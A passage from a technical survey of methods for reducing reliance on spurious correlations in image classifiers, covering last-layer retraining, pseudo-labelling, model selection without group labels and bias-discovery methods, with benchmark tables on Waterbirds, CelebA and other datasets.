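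| Training images whose background matches the bird | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without any mismatched images could classify birds well when the background was removed. Its features contained the information needed to identify the bird, but its last layer also gave weight to the background. On these images, the network's score for a class is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, so changing the last layer's weights can remove most of the background's influence.

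Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) does this in three steps:

1. Train a network on all the training data with standard training.
2. Discard its last layer and compute features $h(x)$ for a separate set of images with attribute labels.
3. Draw equal numbers from each group of this set, $\hat{D}$, and fit a new last layer $w$ by logistic regression:

$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{|\hat{D}|} \sum_{(x,y) \in \hat{D}} \ell\big(w^\top h(x),\, y\big) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

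On Waterbirds, step 3 fits weights for 2,048 features using about 500 images. The penalty sets many of these weights to zero, and without it worst-group accuracy falls from 92.9% to 87.7%. Kirichenko and colleagues also average the weights from ten random draws. Fitting more of the network to so few images does not help, and retraining every layer from scratch on them gave a worst-group accuracy of 35.6%.

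The labelled images should be ones the network has not trained on. DFR reached 80.7% accuracy when step 3 used a balanced subset of the CelebA training set and 88.3% when it used held-out photographs, even though the training set has far more blond men. This is probably because the network had memorised the blond men it trained on, so their features were unlike those of blond men it had not seen. When Kirichenko and colleagues left blond men out of step 1 and used them only in step 3, accuracy rose to 89.0%.

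### When the features are not good enough

DFR cannot recover a signal that the features lack. Without pretraining on ImageNet, DFR reached only 53.9% on Waterbirds, whose 4,795 training images are too few to learn good features from scratch. With ImageNet features and only the last layer trained on Waterbirds, it reached 88.7%, so much of its success on this benchmark comes from pretraining. On CelebA, which has 162,770 training images, DFR reached 85.0% without pretraining.

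A very simple bias can also keep a network from learning the target. Kirichenko and colleagues joined an easy digit (0 or 1) to a harder picture that defined the class. When the digit always matched the class in training and the harder pictures were cars and trucks, a new last layer could not classify the vehicles well. A new last layer could classify coats and dresses well, but it could also do so on a network trained only on the digits. High accuracy after retraining therefore does not prove that the original network learned the target from its training data.

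Reliance on texture is harder to remove this way than reliance on background. On images whose shape and texture conflict, an ordinary ImageNet network classifies by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on Stylized ImageNet raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on the same dataset gave 81.4%.

### Spreading a few labels over the training set

Nam, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Spread Spurious Attribute*, use the labelled examples to estimate the attribute for the rest of the training data. Their method, SSA, works as follows:

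1. Train an attribute predictor on half of the labelled examples, and use the other half to check it.
2. Also train it on its own confident predictions for part of the unlabelled data.
3. Use the predictor to label the remaining data, and repeat with different splits until every training example has a pseudo-label.
4. Train the final model with Group DRO on the pseudo-labelled groups, and choose its settings on the labelled examples.

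In step 2, common groups reach high confidence first and would dominate the predictor's training. SSA therefore sets a separate confidence threshold $\tau_g$ for each group. It fixes the threshold for the smallest group, then raises the others until no group contributes more examples than the smallest one. The loss on an unlabelled example is

$$\mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_a \hat{p}(a \mid x) \ge \tau_{(y,\hat{a})}\Big\}\; \mathrm{CE}\big(\hat{p}(\cdot \mid x),\, \hat{a}\big)$$

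where $\hat{p}$ gives the predictor's probabilities, $\hat{a}$ is its most likely attribute value and CE is cross-entropy.

In one CelebA test, the predictor trained on only 494 labelled photographs, including four of blond men. With a single threshold, it classified 67.8% of blond men as men, slightly fewer than without pseudo-labels (68.7%). Separate thresholds raised this to 75.7%, but the predictor then labelled 7.3% of blond women as men, up from 1.6%. At those rates, the group labelled as blond men in the training set would contain about 1,050 men and 1,670 women. Group DRO still reached 86.7% worst-group accuracy with these labels.

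The table compares worst-group accuracy for different uses of labels. JTT, which upweights the examples an early model misclassifies, uses the labelled validation set only to choose settings.

| Method | Attribute labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | Validation set, for settings | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| DFR | Validation set, for fitting and settings | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
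| SSA | Validation set, for fitting and settings | 89.0% | 89.8% | 76.6% | 69.9% |
| SSA | 5% of the validation set | 87.1% | 86.7% | 76.5% | 69.5% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

Fitting to the validation labels beats JTT on all four datasets and comes close to Group DRO with full labels. DFR needs much less compute than SSA because it only fits a linear layer, but it depends more on the features of the first network.

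*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* uses the labelled examples to weight the training data directly. It builds a reference distribution from the validation set, with extra weight on rare groups. Within each class, it then computes the cheapest way to turn the training distribution into the reference, measuring cost by distance between pretrained features. This gives each training example a number $f_i$, which shows how much the cost would rise if that example had more weight. The final weights are

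$$w_i \;\propto\; w_i^0\, \exp(-f_i/\tau)$$

where $w_i^0$ is a starting weight and $\tau$ controls how far the weights may differ. Because no step uses a model's errors, a mislabelled image does not gain weight merely by having a high loss. The method does need correct class and attribute labels in the validation set.

### The labels used for tuning

Like JTT, LfF and CVaR DRO depend on labelled validation data. Liu and colleagues ran the same comparison of tuning rules for LfF and for CVaR DRO, which minimises the average loss over the fraction of examples with the highest loss. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the test set.

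| Method | Waterbirds, chosen by average | Waterbirds, chosen by worst group | CelebA, chosen by average | CelebA, chosen by worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure (LfF) | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

The losses range from 14 to 53 points. Choosing settings by average accuracy usually led to weaker regularisation and longer training, which let the models fit the rare examples individually. JTT is also sensitive to how long its first model trains. On Waterbirds, it worked well when that model made 40 to 60 passes through the data and worse outside that range.

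Labelled tuning can help standard training almost as much. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues, 2023) lists an earlier result in which standard training, tuned on labelled validation data, reached 86.7% on Waterbirds and 77.8% on CelebA. That equals JTT on Waterbirds and is about three points below it on CelebA. Liu and colleagues also tuned standard training by worst-group accuracy but got only 72.6% and 47.2%, so the range of settings tried must matter a great deal.

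Kirichenko and colleagues note that virtually all methods for spurious correlations use group labels for tuning, and argue that anyone who has these labels should also use them to fit the model. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) still selects the best version of every method by worst-group accuracy, even for methods that use no group labels in training. This treats the methods equally, but a developer without group labels cannot tell from the scores what to expect.

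### SubpopBench: what remains without any labels

In their benchmark, SubpopBench, Yang and colleagues compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text, clinical notes and chest X-rays. For each algorithm and dataset, they tried 16 random hyperparameter combinations and reran the best one with three random seeds. They trained more than 10,000 models to cover all three settings for attribute labels. When attribute labels are missing from the training data, methods that need groups treat each class as a group.

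The table shows worst-group accuracy for some of the methods without attribute labels. "Balanced last layer" (CRT) retrains the last layer with equal numbers of examples from each class.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Average of 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.1% | 57.6% | 59.9% |
| LfF | 75.0% | 53.0% | 52.9% |
| JTT | 71.2% | 48.3% | 60.1% |
| Group DRO on classes | 73.1% | 68.3% | 64.5% |
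| Balanced last layer | 76.3% | 69.6% | 66.1% |
| DFR | 89.0% | 73.7% | 66.2% |

On average, JTT is no better than standard training here and LfF is worse. Methods that only balance the classes average four to six points above standard training. DFR's 89.0% on Waterbirds is probably due to the balanced backgrounds in the validation set, as is Evidential Alignment's result. On CelebA, where the validation set has the same bias as the training set, DFR is about 15 points below its result with labels.

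Attribute labels in training greatly help methods that use groups, such as Group DRO, but make no difference to JTT or standard training. Balancing the data used for the last layer helped with only some kinds of problem. It raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on datasets dominated by spurious correlations and by 11.9 points on those with imbalanced classes. It made no difference where some attribute values were rare, and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points where some were absent from training.

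### Choosing by the worst class

Without attribute labels, a developer can still compute accuracy for each class and choose the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class. Yang and colleagues tested this rule on six datasets by using it to decide when to stop training. The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy each rule lost compared with stopping at the best possible moment.

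| Stopping rule | CelebA | CheXpert | MetaShift | Average of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best worst-class accuracy | 5.0 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Best mean of class accuracies | 4.4 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Best overall accuracy | 18.6 | 30.9 | 1.9 | 15.0 |

The rule works well when the worst group belongs to a rare class. A class's accuracy is the average of its groups' accuracies, weighted by their shares of the class:

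$$\mathrm{Acc}(y) = \sum_a P(a \mid y)\, \mathrm{Acc}(y, a)$$

Weighting Liu and colleagues' group accuracies for standard training on CelebA by each group's share of the training set gives an accuracy of about 87% for blond people and 97% for everyone else. Blond is therefore the worse class, and it contains the worst group, blond men. A model that predicts "blond" more readily will usually classify both blond men and blond women more accurately. But men are under 6% of the blond class, so the rule mainly corrects the imbalance in hair colour and reduces the bias as a side effect.

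Selecting a model by worst-class accuracy should fail when the classes are balanced and the bias lies within them. Suppose that two classes are equally common and 95% of each is bias-aligned. One model is 99% accurate on aligned examples and 40% accurate on conflicting ones, so it is 96% accurate on each class. Another is 94% accurate on every group. Worst-class accuracy equals overall accuracy for both models, so the rule selects the first, although its worst-group accuracy is 54 points lower.

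MetaShift, where the task is to tell cats from dogs, has balanced classes, and the two rules lost almost the same amount there. Both losses are small, but the bias is mild, since the smallest group makes up 8.6% of the training data and standard training already reaches 82.1% worst-group accuracy. A dataset with balanced classes and a severe bias would be a much harder test.

Choosing a model by its worst-group accuracy can also mean choosing one with lower precision. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on their least precise class. A diagnostic model chosen this way could miss fewer cases in a rare group but raise more false alarms.

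### How many labelled examples are enough?

Worst-group accuracy is only as reliable as the number of validation examples in the worst group. If the model's true accuracy on that group is $p$ and the group has $n$ examples, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 80% accuracy, the standard error is about 12.6 percentage points with 10 examples and 4 points with 100, so even 100 examples are too few to reliably detect differences of two or three points between settings.

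Comparing many settings makes the problem worse. Suppose a developer tries 16 settings, each with a true accuracy of 80% on the rare group, and the settings' errors are independent. With 10 examples from that group, there is an 84% chance that at least one setting will score 100%. Real models tend to fail on the same examples, which reduces this effect, but the winning score will still usually be higher than that setting's true accuracy.

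When Liu and colleagues cut the Waterbirds validation set to a twentieth of its size, leaving about six waterbirds on land, JTT's worst-group test accuracy fell from 86.7% to 76.0%. With a tenth of the set, it was 86.9%. On CelebA, JTT still reached 82.2% with a twentieth of the validation set, which included only eight blond men. Tuning on so few examples can work well, but not reliably. SSA lost only two to three points with a twentieth of the labels. One likely reason is that every labelled image helps SSA's predictor learn what water looks like, whereas only the waterbirds on land help measure accuracy on that group.

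If a group is rare, a developer may have to label many examples to find enough of its members. Finding 100 blond men in CelebA would take about 11,700 labels if the photographs were chosen at random, or about 1,750 if the developer used the hair colour already recorded to label only blond people. Even enough correct labels do not guarantee a good choice of model. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* found that validation scores only weakly predicted test scores on one dataset.

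### Choosing settings without attribute labels

Tsirigotis and colleagues replace the attribute with the predictions of a deliberately limited classifier. Their method, uLA, has four steps:

1. Train an encoder by self-supervised learning, which uses the images but not their classes. (For Waterbirds, they used a network pretrained on ImageNet instead.)
2. Freeze the encoder and train a linear classifier on its features to predict the class. Its prediction $b(x)$ stands in for the biasing attribute.
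3. Train the main model, starting from the encoder, with the offset $\eta \log \hat{P}(y \mid b(x))$ added to its score for each class. This is the adjustment that bias-balanced logits make with recorded attributes, with $\eta$ setting its strength.
4. Sort the validation images by true class and by $b(x)$, and choose the settings and stopping point that maximise

$$\min_{y,\,b}\; \Pr\big[f(x) = y \,\mid\, y,\; b(x) = b\big]$$

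In Waterbirds, the waterbirds that the linear classifier misclassifies as landbirds should mostly be on land, so accuracy on them estimates accuracy on the rare group. For tasks with many classes, Tsirigotis and colleagues average the accuracies of the cells instead of taking the lowest.

uLA reached 86.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA, although the CelebA result varied by 3.7 points between runs. JTT, tuned with labels, scored about the same on Waterbirds and 5 points lower on CelebA. On a set of corrupted photographs in which 1% of the training images were bias-conflicting, the correlation between the validation score and balanced test accuracy was 0.82. It fell to 0.69 when the stand-in classifier came from ordinary supervised training. Such a network can fit the training set entirely, and the score then reflects ordinary accuracy instead of accuracy on the hidden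 groups.

The score also keeps the assumption that the limited classifier relies on the bias. Like any rule that uses only inputs and labels, it must choose badly on either Colored MNIST or MCOLOR, and the bad choice will not be visible in the score.

Some groups may be missing from the data. Tsirigotis and colleagues tested this with photographs of coloured objects, where the model had to recognise shape and some combinations of shape and colour never appeared in training or validation. Attribute labels cannot help with tuning in this case, since no validation example belongs to a missing group. With three colours per shape in training, uLA reached 80.5% balanced accuracy, compared with 47.7% for standard training. But the stand-in classifier identified colour poorly, and Tsirigotis and colleagues attribute the gain to the self-supervised pretraining.

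*Discovering environments with XRM* (2023) infers groups for the validation data as well as the training data, so a later method can use both. It chooses the settings for its twin networks based on how many confident mistakes they copy from each other. This removes the need for human group labels, but assumes that more copied mistakes mean a stronger reliance on the bias.

The neural classification tree in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* chooses its settings by the lowest accuracy among its inferred groups. When it decides whether to keep splitting, its allowance for sampling error is

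$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p^\star(1-p^\star)}{n_{\text{worst}}}}$$

where $p^\star$ is the best value so far and $n_{\text{worst}}$ is the number of validation examples in the worst inferred group. At 80% accuracy, the allowance is 8 points with 100 examples and 25 points with 10, so with small groups the rule can accept a tree that is much worse. The paper reports that the inferred score follows true worst-group accuracy closely on its benchmarks. But the groups depend on which branch the model predicts. A waterbird on land that the model sends to the "easy landbird" branch counts as one error among many correct landbirds, and hardly changes that branch's accuracy.

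Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, trains an ordinary network to convergence, which avoids having to stop the first model at the right moment. The method then blurs each training image and flags those whose predicted class changes. The idea is that the network has memorised the bias-conflicting images from fine details that blurring destroys. On Waterbirds, this flagged about 70% of the images in each rare group, compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water.

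Only 169 of the 462 flagged images were bias-conflicting. Kumar then retrained the network, giving the flagged and unflagged images within each class equal total weight. By the reported rates, this raises landbirds on water from 5% to about 18% of the total landbird weight, and waterbirds on land from 5% to about 27% of the total waterbird weight. The background therefore remains a useful but weaker clue. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, while using the true groups gave 85.8%.

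These results come from one dataset and one random seed. Kumar also fixed the amount of blur at about a tenth of the image's width without testing other values. If the best amount differs between datasets, a developer would need a way to choose it, and choosing by worst-group accuracy would again require attribute labels.

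## Can an unknown bias be named and then treated as a known one?

A developer can often turn an unknown bias into a known one by working out which attribute a biased model relies on. Methods that need attribute labels then become available. The change of status takes five steps:

1. Find a candidate attribute, usually from the model's errors or from explanations of its predictions.
2. Describe it well enough for someone else to recognise it.
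3. Check that it affects the model's predictions, and decide whether it should.
4. Label examples with its value.
5. Apply a method that uses the labels, such as Group DRO.

Li and Xu (2021), in *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier*, defined the discovery task formally. They look for an attribute $b$ such that changing only its value changes the prediction $\hat{t}$ for an image $I$:

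$$P(\hat{t} \mid I(b = b_1)) \neq P(\hat{t} \mid I(b = b_2))$$

This is a stricter test than finding more errors on images that have the attribute, because those images may simply be harder to classify.

### Captions of misclassified images

Bias-to-Text (B2T) describes a classifier's errors in words. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, give the following procedure:

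1. Collect the validation images of one class that the classifier gets wrong.
2. Caption them with a captioning model and extract up to 20 common keywords.
3. Score each keyword $a$ by how much closer it is to the misclassified images than to the correctly classified ones, using CLIP's similarity between words and images:

$$s(a) = \mathrm{sim}(a, D_{\text{wrong}}) - \mathrm{sim}(a, D_{\text{correct}})$$

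4. Use the high-scoring keywords for zero-shot labelling of the training images, with descriptions such as "a photo of a bird in the forest".
5. Train with Group DRO on the resulting groups.

The third step filters out words that fit the whole class. Among blond people in CelebA, "man" scores 1.22 and "face" 0.06 (the published scores are evidently scaled up). The classifier is right on 38.2% of the images that match "man", compared with 86.0% of the whole class. But the filter misses "player", which scores 0.42, below Kim and colleagues' cut-off of 1.0, even though the classifier is right on only 27.8% of the images that match it. A person also has to recognise that "forest", "woods" and "branch" all indicate one attribute, a land background.

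Group DRO reached 90.4% worst-group accuracy on CelebA and 90.7% on Waterbirds with B2T's labels, compared with 90.0% and 89.9% with recorded labels. These differences are within the variation between runs. Both are favourable cases, because the biases are easy to see and describe.

B2T also found candidate biases that had not been deliberately built into a benchmark. On ImageNet, a classifier correctly identified 30.0% of ants overall but only 14.7% of those in images matching "flowers", often misclassifying them as bees. "Bee" was also a keyword for the ant images. Either some of these images have the wrong label, as Kim and colleagues found for bees labelled "fly", or the captioning model makes the same mistake as the classifier.

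Say My Name looks for what the images assigned to a class have in common, whether or not the assignment is right. Landbirds that a model mistakes for waterbirds share a water background with the real waterbirds, but not the bird. Ciranni, Molinaro and colleagues (2024), in *Say My Name*, first pick the point in training at which the model is most confident in its mistakes. Their method then has five steps:

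1. For each predicted class $c$, take the misclassified images and ten representative correct ones.
2. Caption them with a large multimodal model.
3. Keep words that appear in at least 15% of the captions.
4. Convert the captions into vectors with a text encoder. Average the correct and the misclassified captions separately, take the midpoint $E(c)$, and subtract the mean over all $C$ classes:

$$E^*(c) = E(c) - \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} E(i)$$

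5. Rank the keywords by their similarity to $E^*(c)$, and remove those that describe the target class.

On CelebA, Say My Name's top keyword was "woman" for blond people and "male" or "man" for non-blond people. It therefore names the value that the model associates with a class, whereas B2T names the value on which the model fails. The subtraction in step 4 removes what all classes share, such as "face", but keeps everything that distinguishes them, including the features that really define each class, so someone must decide in step 5 which words belong to the target.

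Captions may also mention many details that the classifier does not use. *ViG-Bias* (2024) adds visual explanations to B2T so that the captioning model focuses on the regions the classifier used.

Ciranni and colleagues checked their keywords by comparing accuracy on bias-aligned and bias-conflicting test images. Accuracy was 95.7% on aligned images and 47.1% on conflicting ones for Waterbirds, and 92.8% and 68.1% for CelebA. This check needs recorded attributes, so they left out BAR, a set of action photographs that has none. A developer with a newly named bias would have to label some test images first. Even then, a gap in accuracy would not meet Li and Xu's definition. For the ants, a stronger check would be to edit the flowers out of the photographs and see whether the predictions change.

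### SpRAy: clustering explanations

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, groups images by how the model reached its prediction. It needs no captions:

1. Compute a heatmap for each image that shows how much each part contributed to the prediction. Layer-wise relevance propagation does this by passing the output score back through the network. If $z_{ij}$ is what unit $i$ contributes to unit $j$ in the next layer, unit $i$ receives

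$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

2. Connect each heatmap to its nearest neighbours, with stronger links between more similar ones.
3. Use the eigenvectors of the resulting graph to represent each heatmap by a few numbers, and cluster these.
4. Inspect the clusters, decide what the model relied on in each, and label the images accordingly.

A classifier that recognises some horses by their shape and others by a copyright tag in the corner should produce two clusters. The second contains the images with the tag, so clustering both finds the bias and labels the examples.

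Delzer and Bender's *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, from April 2026, tested how well this works with little data and strong correlations. For four of their five image tasks, they used 800 training and 200 validation images and made 98% of at least one class bias-aligned. They built two versions of each of these four tasks, one with a rare group in both classes and one with a rare group in only one class. Each rare group had eight training images and two validation images. The fifth task, on ovarian follicles, used 1,507 images with their natural imbalance.

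SpRAy gave usable labels for five of the nine versions. The table covers the groups that were rare in the data.

| Task | Biasing attribute | Classes with a rare group | Images SpRAy assigned to each rare group | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Background brightness | Both | 10 and 11 | 100% and 82% |
| Brightness of a small square | Background brightness | One | 9 | 100% |
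| Smiling | Opacity of a watermark | Both | 30 and 12 | 20% and 58% |
| Cancer in tissue (Camelyon17) | Colouring, which differs by hospital | One | 11 | 82% |
| Growth stage of follicles | Follicle size | Both | 92 and 145 | 76% and 63% |

SpRAy found six of the ten unsmiling faces with an opaque watermark, but it also put 24 of the other 490 unsmiling faces in the same group. Only 20% of the faces in that group had an opaque watermark because such faces are rare, and any imperfect attribute classifier has the same problem with rare attributes.

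For hair colour, where the biasing attribute was sex, SpRAy produced no usable labels. Its clusters often followed background colour instead. In one version of the tissue data, they followed a black bar that covered part of some images. Delzer and Bender treat these as failures because SpRAy missed the bias they had planted. But background colour and the black bar may also have been real shortcuts, which the study could not check because it had no labels for them.

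Even the usable labels took a lot of manual work. Automatic clustering almost never matched the true groups, so Delzer and Bender drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots after trying many settings. They knew what they were looking for and doubt that someone without this knowledge could get the same results.

### Correcting a model with SpRAy labels

Delzer and Bender then applied four correction methods to the same biased classifiers, once with true labels and once with SpRAy's. The methods were Group DRO, DFR, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC. P-ClArC removes the attribute's direction from the features, and RR-ClArC fine-tunes the model with a penalty on its sensitivity to that direction. The table gives the unweighted average of the four groups' accuracies, in per cent, with true labels first and SpRAy labels second.

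| Method | Squares, both classes | Squares, one class | Smiling | Camelyon17 | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 51.1 | 68.1 | 51.3 | 75.4 | 72.5 |
| DFR | 52.1 / 52.1 | 73.9 / 68.8 | 57.5 / 54.0 | 81.8 / 77.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 |
| Group DRO | 61.3 / 64.2 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 79.2 / 73.5 |
| P-ClArC | 78.6 / 76.1 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 |
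| RR-ClArC | 79.6 / 86.8 | 92.4 / 90.4 | 68.7 / 57.0 | 75.1 / 75.8 | 79.8 / 68.8 |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation (no group labels) | 94.5 | 91.5 | 79.6 | 75.4 | 83.9 |

Averaged over these five versions, using SpRAy labels instead of true labels lowered the scores of DFR, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC by between 3 and 4 points each, and that of Group DRO by under 1 point. DFR lost two-thirds of its gain. The true loss from lacking labels is higher, because the comparison omits the four versions for which SpRAy produced no usable labels.

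The averages also don't show the drop in accuracy for the worst group. On Camelyon17, worst-group accuracy was 42.1% before correction. With true labels, Group DRO raised it to 75.6% and P-ClArC raised it to 65.3%. With SpRAy's labels, Group DRO lowered it to 38.6% and P-ClArC lowered it to 32.2%.

Some scores rose with the less accurate labels, probably because of model selection. With only two validation images per rare group, a poor model can easily get the highest score by luck, and wrong validation labels make this worse. For the smiling task, one of the 20 RR-ClArC models with the highest validation scores did about as well on test images as the best model trained with true labels. A good correction was therefore possible despite the errors in the training labels, but the errors in the validation labels led Delzer and Bender to select another model, which scored 57.0%.

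### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) corrects a model without naming the attribute or assigning groups. It relies on someone who can recognise the target class:

1. Train an image generator on the biased data.
2. For each image, generate versions with small changes that flip the model's prediction.
3. Ask a teacher whether the true class has changed as well.
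4. If it has not, add the new image to the training data with its original label.
5. Fine-tune the model on the enlarged dataset.

Suppose the model changes its prediction to "smiling" when the watermark on an unsmiling face becomes more opaque. The teacher still sees an unsmiling face, so CFKD adds the image to the training data as an example of the rare group that was missing. The teacher does not have to notice the watermark. CFKD also needs no group labels to decide when to stop, because it uses the share of generated images for which the teacher agrees that the class has changed.

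CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine versions and the second highest on two. In the version of the hair-colour task with one rare group, it raised accuracy from 76.2% to 87.2%. No other method exceeded 78.6% there, even with true labels. But on the version of Camelyon17 in the table, the average did not change and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find the cause, partly because judging altered images of tissue requires a pathologist's knowledge.

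The comparison is favourable in one respect, because CFKD's teacher was a classifier trained on balanced data, which a developer with an unknown bias would not have. A human teacher would have to judge four images for every original, whereas labelling the originals directly takes one judgement each once someone has named the attribute. Both authors have co-written papers on CFKD, so an independent test would be useful.

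### MAVias: tagging everything visible

The methods above start from a trained model and try to find its bias. Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2024), in *MAVias*, instead list everything visible in the training images and discourage the model from using whatever is irrelevant to the class:

1. An image-tagging model with a vocabulary of 4,585 words assigns tags to each image.
2. A language model receives the name of the class and the tags, and returns those that describe the object itself, such as "wing" for a bee. All other tags count as irrelevant.
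3. A vision-language model turns each image's irrelevant tags into a single vector.
4. A small added layer and the main model's own classification layer turn this vector into class scores, $z_{\text{tag}}$.
5. Training adds these to the main model's scores, and the developer drops them afterwards:

$$z = z_{\text{main}} + z_{\text{tag}}$$

This makes MAVias a form of the product of experts, in which the main model learns less from a waterbird tagged "sea" than from one tagged "forest". MAVias trains both parts together, so one could come to dominate the other. A second term in the loss therefore ties the size of the main scores to that of the tag scores:

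$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE}(z, y) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\Big(\lVert z_{\text{main}}\rVert - \lambda\, \lVert z_{\text{tag}}\rVert\Big)^2$$

On Waterbirds, this term raised worst-group accuracy from 89.4% to 93.7%. Sarridis and colleagues recommend a smaller $\lambda$ for stronger biases, but this advice is hard to apply when the strength of the bias is unknown.

The 93.7% compares with 88.7% for the best earlier method without attribute labels. On UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object correlate with the type of car, removing both cues lowered accuracy by 6.7 points with MAVias and by 40.1 points with JTT. Sarridis and colleagues also report gains of 11 to 35 points in worst-group accuracy over other methods on groups defined by detected tags, but MAVias supplied those tags, so that test favours it.

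A fairer test of unknown biases uses nine broad ImageNet classes with altered backgrounds. With random backgrounds, MAVias reached 89.6% accuracy, compared with 85.1% for standard training. Spectral decoupling, a generic penalty on large scores that needs neither tags nor a language model, reached 88.9%, so tagging added less than a point to what this penalty achieved. On the original photographs, MAVias was 0.8 points less accurate than standard training.

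### Deciding what is irrelevant

Whether a model should use an attribute depends on the purpose of the task, so it can't be decided from the images or the model's errors alone. Ciranni and colleagues applied their method to a classifier that confused nails with mushrooms, and got "metal" and "rusted" as keywords for nails. They concluded that these were features of the class and that the difficulty was the similar shape of nails and mushrooms. But new nails are not rusty, so a hardware shop might well consider rust a bias.

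The follicle task raises the same problem. Growing follicles tend to be larger, and this correlation may well hold in other laboratories. Delzer and Bender still count size as a bias because the number of cell layers defines the growth stage.

MAVias leaves this judgement to a language model. The main tags it marks as irrelevant for Waterbirds include "yellow" and "brown" for landbirds, and "white" and "fly" for waterbirds. Some of these may describe the bird's plumage or posture, which are legitimate evidence of its type, so discouraging their use could make the model worse. The ImageNet results hint at this problem, because when only the object was visible, accuracy was 91.9% with MAVias and 93.1% with standard training. Sarridis and colleagues suggest that the standard model exploits biases in the object itself, such as colour, but the same gap would appear if MAVias had suppressed useful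 evidence.

They also compared GPT-4o's choices with their own. On CelebA, GPT-4o kept 75.0% of the tags they considered relevant, so the other quarter ended up among the attributes to avoid. Of the tags GPT-4o kept, they considered 18% irrelevant, and training did nothing about those.

A language model's errors may also reflect its own biases. If asked which tags define a bride, for example, it might include "white dress", and MAVias would then not prevent the classifier from failing on brides in red. Sarridis and colleagues try to limit such errors with a detailed prompt. Four smaller language models gave almost the same results on Waterbirds (91.9% to 93.6%), which is some reassurance that the choice of language model matters little. But models trained on similar text can share a bias, so their agreement does not show that their judgement is right.

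Kim and colleagues reply that B2T is meant to assist people, who make the final judgement. They also argue that a meaningless keyword does little harm, because it only creates random groups. Adding the keyword "face" to "man" on CelebA lowered worst-group accuracy from 90.4% to 90.0%. This defence works for Group DRO, which can still use any feature that helps every group, but not for MAVias or P-ClArC, which discourage or remove the attribute itself.

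### Attributes without words

Methods based on captions and tags can miss anything that their models do not describe. When Sarridis and colleagues cut the tagging vocabulary to 10% of its words, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 93.7% to 78.1%. With 30% of the words, accuracy was 91.1%, so the vocabulary need not be complete as long as it covers the bias.

Biases in specialised images are harder to name. B2T's captioning model, ClipCap, produced phrases such as "broken nose" for chest X-rays, and Kim and colleagues conclude that specialised fields need their own captioning models. ClipCap dates from 2021, and current multimodal models would probably do much better. Even a good caption may leave out a faint scanner pattern or a slight difference in staining, because people rarely mention such things.

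Li and Xu's method finds a candidate without words. It searches an image generator for a direction $w$ such that moving along it changes the classifier's prediction as much as possible. For $N$ images generated in sequence, with predictions $P_1, \dots, P_N$, it minimises

$$-\log \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1} \big|P_{i+1} - P_i\big|$$

A penalty keeps the direction away from the target and from any biases the developer already knows. If the faces in the sequence grow older while a classifier's prediction of their sex changes, the attribute is probably age. A person still has to recognise what is changing, and the generator has to be able to produce that change.

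## How much robustness is lost at each step, with one bias and with several?

Scores for different methods usually come from different papers, so a gap between two scores may reflect differences in the network, the tuning or the version of the data rather than the missing attribute labels. Comparisons in which one team trains every method are more informative, although the tuning can still differ.

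### Twelve methods in one benchmark

Sarridis and colleagues ran the twelve methods in VB-Mitigator with five random seeds each. All methods used the same network on a given dataset, and each method's specific settings came from its original paper. The table gives worst-group accuracy. UrbanCars is a set of composite car photographs with two biasing attributes.

| Method | Attribute status | CelebA | Waterbirds | UrbanCars |
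|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAdd | Known and labelled | 89.0% | 94.0% | 84.6% |
| Bias-balanced logits | Known and labelled | 85.7% | 93.2% | 66.2% |
| Separate heads | Known and labelled | 84.9% | 91.6% | 86.1% |
| EnD | Known and labelled | 54.6% | 94.7% | 47.5% |
| Group DRO | Known and labelled | 48.9% | 66.4% | 20.0% |
| FLAC | Known but unlabelled | 84.3% | 91.1% | 62.6% |
| SoftCon | Known but unlabelled | 34.3% | 47.0% | 34.7% |
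| MAVias | Unknown | 84.9% | 95.9% | 80.8% |
| Just Train Twice (JTT) | Unknown | 74.7% | 90.9% | 72.5% |
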